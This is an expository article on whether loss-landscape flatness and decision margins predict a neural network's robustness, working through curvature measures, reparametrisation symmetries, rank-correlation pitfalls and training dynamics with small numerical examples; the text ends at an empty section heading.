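# Loss-landscape flatness and decision margins as predictors of robustness

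## What sharpness, margin and robustness mean

Sharpness measures how fast a trained neural network's errors grow as its internal settings change. Margin measures how far an input lies from the point where the network would give a different answer. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that networks with low sharpness, or flatness, tend to perform well on new data. Some have extended the idea to robustness, the ability to keep giving right answers despite disturbances to the input or the network itself. A measurement that reliably predicted robustness would let developers spot fragile models without running every possible test.

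### A classifier with four weights

A neural network computes its answer from an input and a list of stored numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. For example, a tiny classifier might sort pictures into cats and dogs using only two numbers about each picture, x₁ and x₂. Its weights are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". For each class, it multiplies the inputs by that class's weights and adds the results to get a raw score, called a logit. For the input (3, 1), the cat logit is 3 and the dog logit is 1, so the answer is "cat". The logit margin is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest, which here is 2.

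The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. In this example, "cat" gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88. The loss is a penalty for putting too little probability on the correct class. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Here the loss is 0.13 if the picture shows a cat and 2.13 if it shows a dog. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training examples small.

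The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two classes tie, in this case the line x₁ = x₂. The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point on the boundary. For (3, 1), that point is (2, 2), so the margin is √2, about 1.41. In a deep network, the boundary is a folded surface in a space of thousands of dimensions, and finding the shortest path to it is hard.

### Weight space and input space

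The input margin is a distance between inputs, whereas sharpness is defined in the space of weights. For a fixed dataset, each setting of the weights has an average loss, and these losses form a surface called the loss landscape. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes training as a search over this surface.

Suppose the data are two cats, at (3, 1) and (3, 2). Lowering the first cat weight from 1 to 0.5 raises the average loss from 0.22 to 0.72. Sharpness is the rise in loss when the weights change, measured either for the worst change of a given size or as an average over random changes. Real landscapes have millions of dimensions or more, so researchers look at slices. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) plotted the loss of a language model with 170 million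 weights against distance from those weights in one random direction. A wide valley in such a plot indicates a flat region.

Flatness in weight space may tell us something about robustness to input changes because, in a linear model, some input changes have the same effect as weight changes. In the tiny classifier, halving the first cat weight has the same effect on the picture at (3, 1) as halving x₁. Either change lowers the cat logit to 1.5 and raises the loss to 0.47. If the loss barely changes under such a weight change, it also barely changes under the matching input change. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) starts from this equivalence.

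This equivalence is limited. A weight change affects every input at once. Halving that weight also makes the classifier label the second cat a dog, because its cat logit is now 1.5, below its dog logit of 2, whereas altering the first picture doesn't affect the second. An attacker can also choose a different change for each picture. And a deep network has many nonlinear steps between the input and the final scores, so a weight change can't simply be exchanged for an input change.

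The scale of the weights is a further complication. Doubling all four weights lowers the loss on the first cat from 0.13 to 0.02 and moves the network to a lower point in the loss landscape, where the curvature is different. The decision boundary does not move, so every answer and every input margin stays the same.

### Kinds of robustness

A model can withstand one kind of disturbance and fail under another, so a claim of robustness needs to specify the disturbance. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) separated average-case from worst-case robustness. They defined corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over disturbances that occur in the world and don't depend on the classifier. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, including fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, to photographs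 from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Each corruption has five levels of severity. Three of the 15 are kinds of random pixel noise, such as the grain that can appear in poor light.

Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, in which an attacker picks a small disturbance to defeat one particular classifier. Walter and colleagues call a classifier δ-robust at an input if no change of length δ or less alters its prediction. This definition restates the input margin. For example, no change shorter than 1.41 alters the prediction for the picture at (3, 1). The margin is therefore linked to adversarial robustness by definition, although the distance is hard to compute. Linking sharpness to adversarial robustness requires an argument or evidence.

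Random noise is much less likely to move a point across the boundary than an attack of the same size. A change of length 1.5 can move (3, 1) across, but only if it points almost straight at the boundary, which about one random direction in nine does. With thousands of dimensions instead of two, hardly any random direction would.

Under distribution shift, the images are unedited but come from a different source than the training data, such as new photographers or new places. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to the available natural shifts weakly at best, so tests on artificial corruptions alone can be a poor guide to robustness under natural shifts.

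The remaining kind is robustness to changes in the network's weights. Engineers round weights to save memory, and users train a finished model further on their own data. Sharpness comes closest to measuring this kind of robustness directly, since it measures how the loss changes when the weights change. The match is imperfect because further training moves the weights in a particular direction, which may be neither the worst one nor a typical random one. Researchers can also study changes to the weights and the input together. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) examines flatness in networks trained on adversarial examples, where the loss already includes an attack on the input.

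Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated disturbance. The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on the test data. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 image classifiers. Some classified every training image correctly under attack, but the best of these did so for only 65% of test images. A small gap doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a model that fails on 80% of both sets has a gap of zero.

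### The flat-minimum intuition

In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed that training should look for flat minima, which are large connected regions of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They reasoned that weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than weights at a sharp one, so they take fewer bits to describe. By the principle of minimum description length, the network with the shorter description should do better on new data. Their longer paper, *Flat Minima* (1997), includes a test on a noisy task where no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinarily trained networks exceeded that limit by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, while ten networks trained to find flat minima exceeded it by at most 0.25 points.

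The idea gained a practical use two decades later. Training computes each update from a batch of examples, and engineers had noticed that large batches, which run faster on parallel hardware, produced networks that did worse on test data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six networks with both small and large batches. The large-batch versions scored 0.2 to 5.3 points lower in test accuracy and were roughly 9 to 220 times as sharp. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, where training with smaller batches led to wider valleys. Neither result shows that flatness causes better performance, because batch size may affect flatness and accuracy separately.

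Most later work relies on the idea that a flat minimum should still have low loss after new data shift the loss surface slightly, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Near a minimum w*, changing a single weight w raises the loss by about (a/2)(w − w*)², where a is the curvature. If new data move the minimum by 0.1, the loss at the original weight rises by 0.005 when the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 when it is 100.

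This arithmetic assumes that both surfaces shift equally far and keep their shape. If the flatter surface shifts ten times as far, its loss also rises by 0.5 and the advantage is gone. The original argument about description length and the experiments on batch size both concerned new data from the training distribution. We can't conclude from the intuition alone that fog or an attacker would also shift both surfaces equally far and preserve their shape.

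### Ranking, guaranteeing and training

People want such a measure for at least three purposes. They may want to rank models by robustness so they can choose the most robust one. They may want a guarantee about one model, for instance that no change below a certain size will raise its loss by more than a stated amount. Or they may want a training objective, a quantity to reduce during training in the expectation that robustness will follow.

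A measure used to rank models only has to put them in the right order. A guarantee has to hold for every input it covers, and a bound can do that while being far too loose to tell two models apart. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) notes that nearly all existing bounds on a network's test error were too loose to be informative. It also explains that if adding a measure to the training objective fails to help, this proves little about the measure, because the addition can make optimisation harder or ordinary training may already be lowering the measure.

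*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a case where a measure fails at two of these jobs even though it is a correct upper bound on a form of curvature in a network's last layer. Walter and colleagues had derived a robustness guarantee from this bound. Opazo tested the guarantee on three training examples that share the input 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best possible classifier gives label 1 a probability of two thirds. For that classifier, moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.00232, but the guarantee allows a rise of only 0.000011. The guarantee fails because its derivation assumed that the loss had zero slope at each example, when training had only made the slopes cancel on average.

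The formula has a different defect as a training objective. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged but can make the formula's value arbitrarily large. Training to lower this value can therefore push two models with identical predictions in different directions. The formula could still rank some collection of models well, but only a comparison of models can show whether it does.

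### Which comparison, and Kendall's tau

Predictions also differ in what they compare. Within one model, a measure might identify the inputs that are easiest to disturb. Across training runs of one architecture (one layout of layers and connections), it might identify the better run. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) makes the second kind of comparison. It varies how ResNet-18, a common image network, is trained and reports that flatter runs have smaller gaps between training and test performance. Comparing architectures is harder because networks with different numbers of weights have different landscapes, and a weight change of length 0.1 may not be equivalent in both. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoided such comparisons for this reason.

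Studies that rank models usually report Kendall's tau (τ). It looks at every pair of models and asks whether two quantities put the pair in the same order. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and τ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by that total. Here are four invented models, where robust error means 100% minus robust accuracy:

| Model | Architecture | Sharpness | Robust error |
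|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | 1 | 45% |
| B | small | 2 | 40% |
| C | large | 3 | 60% |
| D | large | 4 | 55% |

If flatness predicts robustness, the sharper model in each pair should have the higher error. This holds for four of the six pairs (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D) but not for the other two (A–B and C–D), so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the expected order is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.33 therefore means that two-thirds of the pairs are in the expected order, and a τ of 0 means that half are, which is no better than chance.

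Within each architecture in the example, however, the sharper model is more robust, and τ is −1. Anyone who used sharpness to choose between A and B would choose wrongly every time, even though the overall figure is positive. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

In large studies, a measure can correlate with generalisation merely because it tracks one property of the network, such as depth. Jiang and colleagues considered a measure that captures depth and otherwise guesses at random. Across their models, it would reach a τ of 0.362 with the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. When they compared only models that differed in a single training setting and averaged the results over settings, τ fell to 0.11.

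Averages can hide failures too. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) checked 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of training experiments. For each measure, there was at least one change of settings where it got the direction of the effect wrong every time. Kim and colleagues found the same problem with adversarial robustness, where τ varied widely between groups of models, so they also computed τ among models that share a given setting, such as the training method.

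Sharpness and performance can be usefully related even when τ is low. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and performance on new data correlate closely, from a weak one, that the flattest models perform well even if some sharp models do too. Only the weak hypothesis holds if the flattest few models in a collection all do well while the sharp ones range from excellent to poor.

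## How the sharpness of a trained network is measured

Ranking networks by sharpness requires a single number for each one. The definition of sharpness doesn't specify how far to move the weights, in which directions, or whether a change of 0.1 should count the same for a large weight as for a small one. Different choices give different measures, which can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

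### Curvature and the Hessian

A simple example is a network with two weights, u and v, that computes f(x) = uvx. Its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, and its loss is ½(uv − 1)². The loss is zero wherever uv = 1, for instance at u = v = 1.

The Hessian, H, is a square table of the loss's second derivatives, with one row and one column per weight. Where uv = 1, its rows are (v², 1) and (1, u²), so at u = v = 1 all four entries are 1. Near a minimum, a small weight change δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ.

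The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature along it. At (1, 1) the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Moving a distance of 0.1 in the direction that increases both weights equally raises the loss to 0.0107, close to the predicted ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01. Moving the same distance in the direction that increases u and decreases v equally raises the loss to only 0.00001, because the product uv hardly changes.

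Two summaries of the eigenvalues of the Hessian, H, are common. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, describes the worst case, since the most harmful weight change of length ρ raises the loss by about ρ²λmax/2. The trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, describes the average case. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ to every weight raises the loss by about ρ²tr(H)/2 on average. The trace is also the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which makes it easier to estimate.

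In the two-weight network, both summaries equal 2 because the loss curves in only one direction. In a network with a million weights, noise with standard deviation ρ has a length of about 1,000ρ, so the two formulas describe weight changes of very different sizes. Dividing the trace by the number of weights gives the mean curvature over all directions. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) reports this mean.

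### The spectrum of a trained network

The Hessian's full set of eigenvalues, called its spectrum, typically has a broad bulk near zero and a few large outliers in trained networks, as Huang and Deng describe. Theorists often compare the bulk with the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix computed from pure noise, but the bulk in real networks has heavier tails. The outliers contain information about the data, and training tends to move the weights along the corresponding eigenvectors.

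Some of the Hessian's zero eigenvalues only reflect redundancy in the weights. In the two-weight network, the loss is flat along the curve uv = 1 because every point on it gives the same function. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) shows that any continuous family of equivalent weight settings produces flat directions of this kind in the Hessian. Finding that a large share of eigenvalues are near zero is therefore weak evidence that the function itself tolerates change. Estimates also can't distinguish a true zero from a tiny curvature. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) therefore excludes a narrow band around zero from its counts of both flat and downward-curving directions.

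A negative Hessian eigenvalue means that the surface curves downwards in some direction, so the weights are not at a minimum. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) found very large negative eigenvalues in an OpenAI open-weight model with 120 billion weights, measured on Wikipedia text. They took this as a sign that the model had not memorised the text. In such cases the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, can be a misleading measure of sharpness because positive and negative curvature cancel.

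### Estimating curvature without the full matrix

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. The standard methods use only its product with a chosen vector v, called a Hessian-vector product. One way to approximate Hv is to compute the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) at two points, one a small step ε along v from the current weights and the other the same step in the opposite direction, then divide the difference between the two gradients by 2ε. Each product requires two gradient passes.

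If the step size ε is too large, the curvature changes along the way, and if it is too small, rounding errors outweigh the difference. In tests on Pythia-160M, a small language model, Granziol and Juarev saw clear outliers in the spectrum for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and 0.01, the outliers vanished and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

Automatic differentiation can compute the product without a step size by differentiating the gradient again. The fast attention code that most language models use doesn't support this second differentiation, so *Momentum Streams* used plain attention code for its measurements. It used the same batches of text for every model.

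Power iteration uses these products to find λmax:

1. Pick a random direction of length 1.
2. Multiply it by H.
3. Rescale the result to length 1.
4. Repeat until the factor by which H stretches the vector settles down. That factor is the eigenvalue.

At the point (1, 1), multiplying the starting vector (1, 0) by H gives (1, 1). Rescaling this to length 1 gives (0.71, 0.71), which H stretches by a factor of exactly 2. Power iteration finishes quickly here because the other eigenvalue is zero. If the second eigenvalue were 90% of the first, it would take 44 rounds to cut its relative contribution to 1% of the starting level. The method finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, so at a point that isn't a minimum it may return a negative one.

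For language models, such solvers can need hundreds of iterations and may still fail to converge (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*). Most earlier studies of the largest eigenvalue therefore used networks of around 10 million weights.

Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of the Hessian H. It draws a vector r whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, computes Hr, and takes the dot product of r and Hr. At the point (1, 1), the vector r = (1, 1) gives 4 and r = (1, −1) gives 0, which average to the trace, 2. The average equals the trace because each diagonal entry of H is multiplied by (±1)² = 1, while the off-diagonal entries get random signs and average to zero. Each random vector requires one Hessian-vector product.

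Researchers estimate the whole spectrum of H with stochastic Lanczos quadrature. The method starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies by H, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. The coefficients recorded over m steps form a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the outliers of H and, with suitable weights, the shape of the bulk. *WinQ* (2026) explains that random starting vectors are enough because the density of eigenvalues can be written as a trace, so Hutchinson's argument applies.

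With s starting vectors, the method needs s × m products. Memory is often the tighter limit. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, so the same eigenvalue appears several times as "ghosts". Preventing this requires storing all m vectors, each with as many entries as the model has weights. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) used 1,200 steps with full storage. For a model with 32 billion weights, 1,200 vectors of 16-bit numbers would take up about 77 terabytes.

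*HessFormer* (2025) analysed a model with 70 billion weights but could not go beyond about ten steps because of ghost eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev also used ten steps for the 120-billion-weight model. Ten steps give at most ten points per starting vector, which is enough to show that large negative eigenvalues exist but too few to show the shape of the bulk in detail.

Treating each layer separately ignores curvature that involves two layers at once. This is a serious problem for λmax, which depends on how layers interact, but it doesn't affect the trace, which uses only diagonal entries, all of which lie within single layers. Granziol and Juarev tested this shortcut on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. The layer-by-layer products had an average relative error of 0.94, meaning the error was nearly as large as the true products.

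### Moving the weights directly

Researchers can also measure the rise in loss directly, without computing the Hessian. For average-case sharpness, they add random noise to the weights, compute the loss, subtract the original loss, and average over many draws. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), noise with standard deviation 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01005 on average, compared with an estimate of 0.01 from the Hessian's trace.

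Researchers estimate worst-case sharpness by using gradient ascent to search for the most harmful change to the weights. They start near the trained weights, compute the gradient, take a step that increases the loss, bring the change back to the allowed size if it has become too big, and repeat. Andriushchenko and colleagues used Auto-PGD, an algorithm designed for attacks on inputs that sets its own step sizes. About 20 steps were usually enough. The search may miss the true maximum, so its result is a lower limit on the worst case.

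Measured sharpness also depends on how the data is used. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed worst-case sharpness separately on batches of 256 examples and averaged the results. The average is at least as high as the value found with a single weight change for the whole dataset, because each batch gets the change that increases its loss most.

| Method | What it estimates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
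| Power iteration | Largest eigenvalue | Two gradient passes per round, sometimes hundreds of rounds |
| Hutchinson's method | Trace | Two gradient passes per random vector |
| Lanczos quadrature | Whole spectrum | Two gradient passes per step, plus storage of all vectors to avoid ghosts |
| Random perturbation | Average-case sharpness | One forward pass per draw |
| Gradient ascent | Worst-case sharpness | One gradient pass per step, about 20 steps |

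Sharpness can be measured directly at any distance from the trained weights, whereas the Hessian describes the loss surface only very close to them. The two methods can give different results when the surface is curved at a small scale but flat at a larger one. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) uses both kinds of measure because they can differ substantially in how well they explain performance on new data.

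### The rescaling objection

The two-weight network computes the same function at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), since uv = 1 at both points. But the rows of the Hessian at (10, 0.1) are (0.01, 1) and (1, 100), so its largest eigenvalue is 100.01, compared with 2 at (1, 1). By this measure, the network is about 50 times as sharp at (10, 0.1).

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling weights can change the measured sharpness of networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number α and dividing those of the next layer by α leaves every output the same, but it divides the curvature within the first layer by α² and multiplies the curvature within the next by α². Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has a counterpart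 that gives the same outputs but whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large.

The objection also applies to the oldest definition of flatness, the size of the connected region around a minimum where the error stays roughly constant. In the two-weight network, that region is a band around the curve uv = 1, which narrows as it extends outwards but never ends and has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues proved that the region has infinite volume for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero, so this definition makes all such minima equally flat.

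This argument shows that a network can perform well on new data without having low raw sharpness. But ordinary training may not produce networks as unbalanced as (10, 0.1). If training keeps the layers balanced, raw sharpness could still rank trained networks well.

Raw sharpness also reflects how sensitive a network is to absolute changes in its weights. Adding 0.05 to v changes the output by 5% at (1, 1) but by 50% at (10, 0.1), so the first network should hold up better when all weights are rounded to the same fixed grid. If each weight instead has an error of 5% of its own size, the two networks are equally fragile. Both respond identically to every corrupted or adversarial input, so a measure that gives them different values can't be measuring robustness to inputs alone.

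### Adaptive sharpness

The usual fix is to scale each weight change to the size of the weight. This multiplies the Hessian entry for weights i and j by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. At (1, 1), the Hessian doesn't change. At (10, 0.1), the diagonal entries become 0.01 × 10² = 1 and 100 × 0.1² = 1, and the off-diagonal entries stay at 1 × 10 × 0.1 = 1. Both scaled Hessians consist entirely of ones, so each has a largest eigenvalue of 2.

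Adaptive sharpness applies this idea to changes of any size. The average-case version adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ| to each weight wᵢ and takes the mean rise in loss. The worst-case version takes the largest rise over all changes δ for which the list of proportional changes δᵢ/|wᵢ| has length at most ρ. For small ρ, Andriushchenko and colleagues give the limits as follows, where H̃ is the scaled Hessian:

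- average case: (ρ²/2) tr(H̃)
- worst case, at a minimum: (ρ²/2) λmax(H̃)

Away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness depends mostly on the slope of the loss. It is about ρ times the length of the gradient, after each entry of the gradient is multiplied by the size of its weight. A network that stopped training early can therefore look sharp just because its loss is still falling steeply. In average-case sharpness, the slope cancels out because noise is as likely to point uphill as downhill. To keep slopes from dominating, Andriushchenko and colleagues restricted one set of experiments to networks with at most 1% training error.

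They often used another version of the worst case, in which every weight may change by up to the same proportion, such as 0.2%. Any reparametrisation that only multiplies individual weights by constants also leaves this version of adaptive sharpness unchanged. Examples are ReLU rescaling and rescaling the weights that feed into a normalisation layer, which removes their scale.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the overall scale of the logits. Once a classifier gets all its training examples right, scaling up its logits pushes both the loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero. Logit normalisation prevents this by dividing the logits for each input by their standard deviation across classes. For the cat-and-dog classifier, the logits (3, 1) have a standard deviation of 1, so they stay the same. Doubling them to (6, 2) doubles the standard deviation, so dividing by it gives (3, 1) again.

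However, normalising the logits removes some of the information about the size of the logit margin. With only two classes it removes all of it, because the normalised gap is always 2, no matter how narrow the original margin was.

### Relative sharpness

Relative sharpness is computed for a single layer. In *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021) started from the features φ, the values that enter a layer with weight matrix w. Changing the features from φ to φ + Aφ, for any matrix A, has the same effect as changing the weights from w to w + wA. This weight change grows with w, so they combined the layer's curvature with the size of its weights. Their measure stays the same when layers or neurons are rescaled. In the usual simplified formula, it is the squared norm of the layer's weights (the sum of their squares) times the trace of the layer's Hessian. For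 the weight v in the small network, this is v²u², which is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

Most applications use the last layer before the softmax, where the simplified formula is an upper bound on the exact measure. For a single input with features h, last-layer weights W and class probabilities p, Opazo writes the two as:

- exact: ‖h‖² tr(WᵀPW), where P = diag(p) − ppᵀ
- simplified: ‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²)

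Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes the simplified value but not the exact one. For the cat picture at (3, 1), with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the exact value is 2.1 and the simplified value is 4.2. Adding (10, 10) to both weight vectors leaves the probabilities and the exact value unchanged but raises the simplified value to 928.

Opazo fixes this by first subtracting the average row from every row, which gives the lowest value the simplified formula can take for that predictor. In this example it is 2.1, matching the exact value. Large shifts like (10, 10) may be rare in practice, but statisticians often set one class's weights to zero as a reference. Averaged over the choice of reference class, this doubles the simplified value compared with centred rows.

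### Symmetries inside attention

Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many image models, allow a further kind of reparametrisation. An attention layer compares tokens using the product of its query and key weight matrices. Multiplying one of these by any invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse leaves the product unchanged. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) pointed out in *Hide & Seek* that adaptive sharpness accounts for this change only when it amounts to rescaling individual weights.

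For example, let q and k be vectors of two weights each, and let the loss be ½(q·k − 1)². With q = k = (1, 0), the largest eigenvalue of the scaled Hessian is 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71) lowers it to 1, even though q·k is still 1 and the network computes the same function. The largest eigenvalue of the raw Hessian is 2 in both cases, so the scaling introduces the ambiguity here.

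The table lists which changes leave each measure the same. The first three are reparametrisations. The last keeps the answers but alters the probabilities.

| Measure | Rescaling between layers | Common shift of softmax rows | Invertible matrix in attention | Scale of the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue or trace of the raw Hessian | changes | same | changes | changes |
| Adaptive sharpness | same | changes | changes | changes |
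| Adaptive sharpness with logit normalisation | same | changes | changes | same |
| Relative sharpness of the last layer, simplified | same | changes | same | changes |
| Relative sharpness of the last layer, exact | same | same | same | changes |

The last-layer measures pass the attention test only because they ignore the attention weights altogether, along with everything else before the last layer.

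Da Silva and colleagues proposed a more general fix called geodesic sharpness, which treats all equivalent weight settings as one point and perturbs the network along the shortest paths in the resulting curved space. To first order, it matches adaptive sharpness, and the higher-order terms account for the rest of the symmetry. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) also defines flatness on such a space, treating networks as the same if they differ only in the scaling or order of their hidden units.

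### Two norms of one predictor

Removing every symmetry would still leave more than one valid measure of sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this with a diagonal linear network, which multiplies two lists of weights, u and v, entry by entry to get the coefficients of a linear predictor, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. If the training inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, as they assumed, then at a minimum and up to a constant factor, the trace of the raw Hessian is the sum of all uᵢ² + vᵢ², and its largest eigenvalue is the largest single uᵢ² + vᵢ². Multiplying u by α and dividing v by α changes both values.

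Average-case and worst-case sharpness depend only on β when changes to uᵢ are scaled by √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and changes to vᵢ by the inverse. Average-case sharpness then equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, ‖β‖₁, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient, ‖β‖∞.

Which of the predictors β = (1, 0, 0, 0) and β = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is flatter depends on the measure of sharpness. Their coefficients sum to 1 and 2, so the first is flatter on average. Their largest coefficients are 1 and 0.5, so the second is flatter in the worst case. If each change is scaled by the size of its weight, as adaptive sharpness normally does, the average case becomes the sum of squared coefficients, which is 1 for both, so they are equally flat on average.

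The measure that best predicts performance on new data depends on the data. A small ‖β‖₁ is a good sign when only a few inputs matter, but a small ‖β‖∞ is a better one when all inputs matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 of these networks on a task where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The suitably scaled trace tracked test loss better than the raw trace did, with a Kendall's tau of around 0.8. The scaled trace and the scaled largest eigenvalue could move in opposite directions. Nobody knows the equivalent of this sparsity for images or text, so we can't yet use theory to choose the right measure in advance.

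### Why sharpness tracks the learning rate

Sharpness also depends on how the network was trained, above all on the learning rate η. At each step, gradient descent subtracts η times the slope of the loss from each weight. At a distance w from a minimum with curvature a, the slope is aw, so one step changes the distance from w to (1 − ηa)w. The distance shrinks if a is below 2/η and grows if a is above it.

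With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. In the two-weight network, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1), where the largest eigenvalue is 2. It can't settle at (10, 0.1), because each step there multiplies a small deviation along the steepest direction by about 9. Gradient descent at this learning rate therefore can't settle at the sharpest of the twins that Dinh and colleagues constructed, even though their loss is just as low.

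Networks often end up close to this limit. When gradient descent uses the full dataset at every step, the largest eigenvalue tends to rise during training, which researchers call progressive sharpening. It stops rising near 2/η and then hovers there, at the "edge of stability". Training doesn't diverge there because, once the weights start to oscillate along the sharpest direction, higher-order terms in the loss push them towards less curved regions.

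The threshold depends on the training algorithm. Kalra and colleagues derived it for training with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η and decay strength γ, it is 2/η − γ. For Adam, which is used to train most language models, it is (2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ controls how much past gradients count. At the common setting β₁ = 0.9, (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) is 19. Adam's threshold applies to a Hessian rescaled by Adam's step size for each weight, so the eigenvalues of this Hessian can't be compared directly with those of the raw Hessian.

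Kalra and colleagues also use the link between sharpness and learning rate to estimate sharpness. They try larger and smaller steps along the current update until they find the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which the loss goes up, and they define critical sharpness as 2/η_c. The search takes five or six forward passes and no second derivatives. They used this measure to observe progressive sharpening in OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. For plain gradient descent on a nearly quadratic loss surface, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, with most weight on the directions where the gradient is largest, so it can't exceed λmax. It can be much lower if the gradient mostly points along flatter directions.

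Sharpness is linked to the learning rate, so in a study that varies the rate, sharpness may predict performance only because it indicates which rate each network was trained with. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and kept those that fitted the training data. Networks trained at higher learning rates tended to have lower adaptive sharpness, especially among those with the same data augmentation. High rates can help when training from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can damage the model's existing useful features. Low sharpness could therefore accompany better performance in one study and worse performance in another.

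### When random batches flatten or sharpen

Most networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of the data. The resulting noise usually keeps sharpness below the limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so SGD tends to find flatter solutions than full-batch descent at the same learning rate, as Huang and Deng note. They add that this tendency can reverse when the labels are noisier in some respects than in others.

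The reversal comes from *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row, trained on labels that contain random errors. At small learning rates, SGD roughly minimises the loss plus a penalty on the size of the batch gradients. Among weight settings with equally low loss, it drifts towards the one where these gradients fluctuate least.

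With a single output, the loss is also flattest at the weights where label errors produce the smallest gradients. In the two-weight network, a label error of e produces a gradient with squared length e²(u² + v²), and u² + v² is the sharpness. This squared length is about 50 times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), so SGD drifts towards (1, 1).

When a network has several outputs, a solution with lower fluctuation can be sharper. Each output's sensitivity to the weights contributes to the fluctuation in proportion to the noise in that output's labels, whereas all outputs are weighted equally in the sharpness. SGD can therefore lower the fluctuation by moving to a solution with steep curvature in the outputs with clean labels. Xu and colleagues proved that, in their model, SGD finds the flattest solution only if the noise is the same in every output direction. As the noise becomes more uneven,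 the solution becomes sharper, without limit. For a very deep network with two outputs, their formula gives a solution about three times as sharp as the flattest one when the standard deviation of the label noise is ten times as large in one output as in the other.

They found the same trend in experiments with nonlinear networks, including transformers. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch descent partway through training stopped the sharpening, as the theory predicts. They conjecture that language models may sharpen for this reason, since words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. The theory assumes learning rates too small to produce the edge of stability, but it describes a case in which two networks with the same architecture and learning rate differ in sharpness because of the noise in their labels.

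## Why flat weights do not guarantee robust inputs

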